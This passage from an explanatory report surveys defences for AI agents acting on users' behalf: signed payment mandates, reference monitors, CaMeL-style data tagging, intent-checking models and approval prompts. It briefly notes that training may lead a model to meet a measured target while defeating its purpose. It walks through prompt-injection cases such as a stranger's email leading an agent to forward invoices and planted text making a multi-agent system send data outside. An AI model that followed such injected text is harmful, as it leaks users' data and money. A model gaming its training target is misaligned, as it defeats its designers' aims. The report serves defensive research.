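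In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes putting the checks in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and holds the money. The contract releases a payment only if the purchase fits a mandate the user has signed. The agent could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It could prove to a shop that €119 was within the limit without revealing that the limit was €120, which would discourage the shop from pricing the next pair at €119.99. Acharya analysed threats to the design but did not test it, and accepts that an agent could still behave badly within its permissions.

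Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a working proof of this kind for single requests. They distinguish between evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request follows the rules, and evidence of what the agent then did. A proof about a request for size 42 does not show that the software went on to order size 42. They leave linking the proof to the action as an open problem, and their prototype does not yet include the part of the model that covers a request's circumstances.

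### The intent gap

Surapani and colleagues want services to judge each action, not just the credential behind it. They list "semantic delegation gaps" between a person's instruction and an agent's permissions among the causes of failures particular to agents. A mandate narrows these gaps considerably because it states some of the task in a form that software can check.

The intent gap remains. It is the difference between proof that a key approved something and proof that a person meant this particular action. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as evidence of "what the user actually approved". This is more accurate than the protocol's name, because the user approved five shoes and a price limit but meant to get a pair that would be good to run in.

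For many purchases, the gap may be small enough to accept. The shoe mandate caps the loss at €120 if the companies prevent reuse. If one purchase in a hundred lost the user the full amount, the average loss would be €1.20 per purchase. The actual loss would usually be lower, because EU consumers can generally return goods bought online within 14 days. Many people would pay that much to avoid an evening of comparing shoes, and they also make poor choices when they do the shopping themselves.

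This argument works best for cheap goods that the buyer can return. It is weaker for medicine or irreversible payments. The cap also doesn't limit the attacker's total takings. If a misleading page persuades 10,000 agents to spend €119 each, the shop takes €1.19 million, even though no user loses more than their limit.

A narrower mandate reduces the gap further, but the user has to do more work to specify it. If it names one shoe, one shop and one price, the user has already made almost all the decisions the agent could have made. A sensible system would use loose mandates for small, reversible purchases and ask the user to approve the final cart for purchases that are large or hard to reverse.

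### What payment law makes of a signature

The EU's second payment services directive, PSD2, generally requires strong authentication for remote electronic payments and links it to a specific amount and payee. Under the detailed rules, the bank must make the payer aware of both, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. A closed AP2 mandate similarly ties the user's approval to the amount and payee, and also to the contents of the cart. An open mandate fits these rules less well, because the user signs before the final amount, and sometimes the payee, is known.

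Under PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, a record that the payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that they authorised it. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the directive, but the existing rules continue until the new ones apply.

This contrasts with AP2's description of its records as "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot later deny them, and with a similar claim by Acharya. A valid signature shows that someone or something used the key. If malware made the trusted surface sign without the user's approval, the mandate would still look valid, and the user would need the law's protection against being held to it. By contrast, the buyer of the poor shoe did approve the limits, and would probably do better to return the shoe than to dispute the payment.

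### The Bybit theft

A signature can also be deliberate and still not reflect what the signer wanted. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Several authorised people had to sign any transfer from the wallet, and they signed what they believed was a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. Their signatures were genuine and their keys stayed secret, but the thieves had tampered with the wallet provider's web page so that it displayed the routine transfer while sending a different transaction for signature, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

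Requiring more signers did not help because they relied on the same false display. A hash alone would not have been enough either. It ties the signature to an exact transaction, but people cannot read a hash, so they depend on a screen to show them what it represents. Blackburn and colleagues note that the same thing can happen in ordinary business payments when the screen two managers approve does not match the payment file the company sends.

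AP2's trusted surface shows users what they are about to sign, as did the page that misled Bybit's signers. Keeping language models out of it protects it from prompt injection, but not from an attack like the one on Bybit, which did not need a language model. AP2 lets the trusted surface be part of the shopping agent's own app, as long as that part runs ordinary code. A separate wallet app or device would be safer for large payments, because an intruder who took over the shopping app could not also change what the user saw before signing. The wallet would need to display the shop, the shoes and the price in words, since a user who sees only a code has to trust some other screen to explain it.

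## Can intent be checked when the agent is about to act?

A mandate sets limits before the agent starts work. By the time the agent is about to act, it has named the operation, the recipient and the data it wants to send, so a system has more information to check. The system can compare the request with fixed rules, trace where each part of it came from, have a model judge whether it fits what the user asked for, or stop and ask the user. Each of these checks would have worked differently in the earlier inbox example, where a stranger's email led an agent to forward invoices when its user had asked only for a summary.

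### Rules outside the model

Operating systems have long used a *reference monitor*, a trusted program that approves or rejects every request from programs it does not trust. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain that it must check each request afresh, because circumstances may have changed since the last one. The equivalent for agents is a policy enforcement point, which sits between the agent and its tools and applies rules that the agent cannot change. In the inbox, it would work like this:

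1. The user asks for a summary of today's email. The system records what this task allows, which is reading today's messages and nothing else.
2. The agent asks to read the messages. The enforcement point finds this in the record and lets the request through.
3. The messages come back, and the system labels their contents as outside text.
4. The agent asks to forward the invoices. The record does not include sending, so the enforcement point refuses, even though the agent's token would allow it.
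5. The enforcement point logs the request and the rule it broke. The user can then confirm the refusal or allow the action once.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which text in a calendar invitation asks for salary information. They point out that the enforcement point refuses the request without needing to recognise the text as hostile. It would therefore also block the same request if the agent made it by mistake.

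The outcome depends on where the rules run, because each position gives a different view of the request.

| Where the rules run | What they can use in the inbox example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the software that runs the agent | The user's task, the messages read so far and the proposed action | A request sent by another route avoids them |
| In a wrapper around the mail tool | The recipient and the attachments | They cannot tell this forward from one the user wanted |
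| At the mail service | A valid token and an outside address | They must allow or refuse all such mail, unless the request carries more information |

Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. They put the time for each detailed check at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per call, a task with 200 tool calls would take 20 seconds longer. That delay would matter to someone waiting for an answer, but hardly at all for a task that runs overnight.

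Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. A phone app does a known job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, while an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track bugs. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the rules have to change, but the agent's memory may already contain text from strangers. Clearing the memory would make it safe to write new rules, but the agent would lose its earlier work.

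A model could write the rules from the user's request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that hostile text could persuade a model that writes its own rules to allow too much. The user could approve the rules first, which takes effort, or a company could prepare templates for common tasks, which gives up some flexibility.

Strict rules also stop some useful work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that an enforcement layer reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent was tested on AgentDojo, which pairs ordinary tasks with planted attacks. The figure assumes that someone was available to approve actions that needed only approval to proceed, and the researchers simulated those approvals.

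Fixed rules would help less if the user had said "deal with my inbox", because the record would then have to allow sending. A rule could limit replies to people who had written that day, but it would still allow a reply to the stranger, who had also written that day.

### Tracking where information came from

A system can apply a more precise rule if it knows which text supplied the recipient's address and who may read the attachment. *Information-flow control* labels data with its origin and restricts where it may go.

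The best-known design of this kind for agents is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on a proposal that Willison had made two years earlier, to split an agent between two models. A *privileged* model plans the work but never sees outside text. A *quarantined* model reads outside text but has no tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

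1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. It fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The privileged model never sees this answer.
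4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against the user's rules. If the address belongs to someone the user trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Splitting the work between two models stops a stranger's text from adding a step to the program. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that the text can still influence what the quarantined model returns, so the reminder could still go to the wrong address. The tags prevent that. *CaMeLoT* (2026) similarly describes the two models as protecting the plan and the tags as protecting the data that moves through it.

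For the inbox summary, the program would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and display the result. It would have no sending step, so the invoices would stay where they were. The stranger could still distort the summary, perhaps by making a false bill look urgent. If the user had also asked for replies, the program would include a sending step, and the tags would matter more. If the invoices were tagged as readable only by the user and an accountant, the interpreter would refuse to send them to the stranger.

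### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL blocks attacks but prevents agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was run on the full AgentDojo test, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers' own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, and someone who knew the code better might have gotten better results from it.

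A separate test shows how much of the loss comes from the rules on data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its rules on, about half as many as with them off. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on outside text, for example to pay a bill described in a file, which strict rules forbid.

The split between models reduces task completion even without the data rules. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, turned those rules off and tested five models on 112 tasks in which one agent directs several others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write its program before any results come back. Stronger models seem to be better at this, so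 the loss may continue to shrink.

### CaMeL's successors

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent correctly treated the database's contents as data, but then included them in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent mistook text planted in the data for part of its instructions and also sent the summary to an outside address.

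Multi-CaMeL, a proposed remedy, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps tool results out of the instructions. It was tested with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
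| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that fails at many tasks can have a low figure in the first column even if it is easy to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For instance, CaMeL labels only the results of steps that run, so it misses secrets that a program reveals by skipping a step. They designed a programming language that labels every value, and gave a computer-checked proof that outside text cannot influence protected actions unless the program explicitly allows it. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its data rules off. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

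Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, and a "from a file" label could not distinguish the real bill from the false one. When the researchers stopped the agent from trusting outside text, they blocked the attack, but the agent could no longer do the task. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind.

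Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect, because the plan has to allow for every page and pop-up in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading page could not add a step to the plan, but it could make the agent take the wrong branch.

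Under strict tracking, an agent that has read one outside message may be unable to do anything important afterwards. Other systems aim to recover some of this lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) describes one that lets the agent examine outside text in a side branch, which can return only results in a fixed format, so the main task can continue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Prudentia, which separates permission to trust data from approval to act. For example, a user might accept that an address in an email is genuine without wanting the invoices sent there.

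*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how the arrangement of agents affects the loss. A good balance between direct communication and isolation reduces it, but only up to a point. To reduce it further, someone or something has to decide when to relax a restriction.

### A model that compares the action with the request

A second model could make that decision by comparing the proposed action with the user's request. In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) tested such a check for chains of agents in US government agencies. The check looks for suspicious words, then uses a small language model to judge whether a subtask contradicts the original goal. It then applies two fixed rules, one listing the calls an agent may make to other software and the other the types of output it may return.

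The test had 150 attacks and 366 harmless requests.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent check with an off-the-shelf model | 20 | 130 | 0 |
| Permitted calls | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Permitted calls and permitted outputs | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The two fixed rules caught every attack without the intent check, which mainly helped by stopping some attacks earlier. Training the small model on 190 government examples raised its detection rate to 88%, but it also wrongly flagged 12% of harmless requests, and another rule had to suppress these false alarms.

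The perfect total is weak evidence because Patil designed both the defence and the attacks, and acknowledges building each category of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The more informative test used descriptions reworded to get past the intent check, which caught 3 of 23 (13%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 32%, and even 32% would be poor.

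Some requests do not contain enough information for any judge to determine intent. One of Patil's examples is "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean supporting veterans or selling their details to insurers.

In larger tests of related defences, attackers who knew how the defences worked broke twelve that had looked strong in fixed tests, with success rates above 90%. These defences relied on training a model to resist hostile text or on detecting such text, rather than on comparing an action with a request. But a language model used to make that comparison may have similar weaknesses.

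In the inbox example, a capable model acting as judge should easily detect that forwarding invoices isn't part of writing a summary. It would be safest to show the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, because the stranger's email could mislead it as it misled the agent. If the request were "deal with my inbox", the judge would need the email to interpret the action, and would then have to guess whether the user wanted this person to have the invoices.

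### Asking the user

An approval prompt is the closest equivalent to the button on a car fob, because both require a person to do something before the system acts. But a driver presses the button after deciding to open the car, while a user clicks in response to the agent's proposal, which may have originated with a stranger. The click is therefore weaker evidence of intent, and its value depends on how well the user understands the proposal.

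Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" makes the user the confused deputy. They want the prompt to show the operation, the recipient, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The user should also be able to narrow or edit the action, not just accept or refuse it. In the inbox example, many users might agree to "Allow the agent to send email?", but far fewer would agree to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address if the prompt showed that the suggestion came from that day's email and that they had asked only for a summary. The user also has to be able to trust that the screen shows the action the system will carry out.

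Even a clear prompt loses its value if it appears too often. *APPA* warns that mandatory approvals cause fatigue, and Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Willison notes that fatigue can affect careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

People stop reading approval prompts because harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 250 days. Someone who approves everything will be right 99.99% of the time and will finish work sooner than a colleague who reads each prompt. Careful and careless users should therefore both have high approval rates. To tell them apart, a company would have to plant harmful requests and count how many its users refuse. *Bounded Agents* simulates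 approvals, so it can show how much work gets done if someone approves, but not whether a real person would notice a harmful request.

Users are more likely to catch a harmful action if the agent asks for approval less often. Surapani and colleagues would let the agent do low-risk reading without asking, log it, and prompt the user only when the consequences are serious or hard to undo, as with payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If this cut 40 prompts a day to two and the harmful action still triggered a prompt, one prompt in 500 would be harmful instead of one in 10,000. Harmful prompts would still be rare, but the user would have more time to consider each prompt.

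### Must the decision be made outside the model?

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that security needs parts that behave the same way every time. Chips can mark areas of memory so that nothing stored there runs as a program. This protection would be much less useful if it worked only 99% of the time, because attackers would look for the cases where it failed. Willison makes the same point about detectors, writing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Surapani and colleagues add that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what designers want, so a model may meet the target while defeating its purpose. They see this as a reason to put the decision outside the component that training shapes.

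The case for relying on the model has grown stronger as models have improved. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues without outside protection. Adding CaMeL could not have made the model safer in that test, but did reduce the number of tasks it completed. Fixed rules also depend on judgement, since someone has to interpret the user's request to write them. When the payment file was replaced, only a judge that understood the contents could have noticed the problem.

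Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result of zero in 949. Their attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model in a large competition. Even for these fixed attacks, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%.

The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent puts an email in the wrong folder, the user can move it back, so the model's judgement is probably enough, and a drop of 13 percentage points in completed tasks would be a lot to give up for more certainty. If the agent sends invoices to a stranger, nobody can take them back. An outside rule is worth having in that case, even with a very good model, because a wrong refusal only delays the user briefly.
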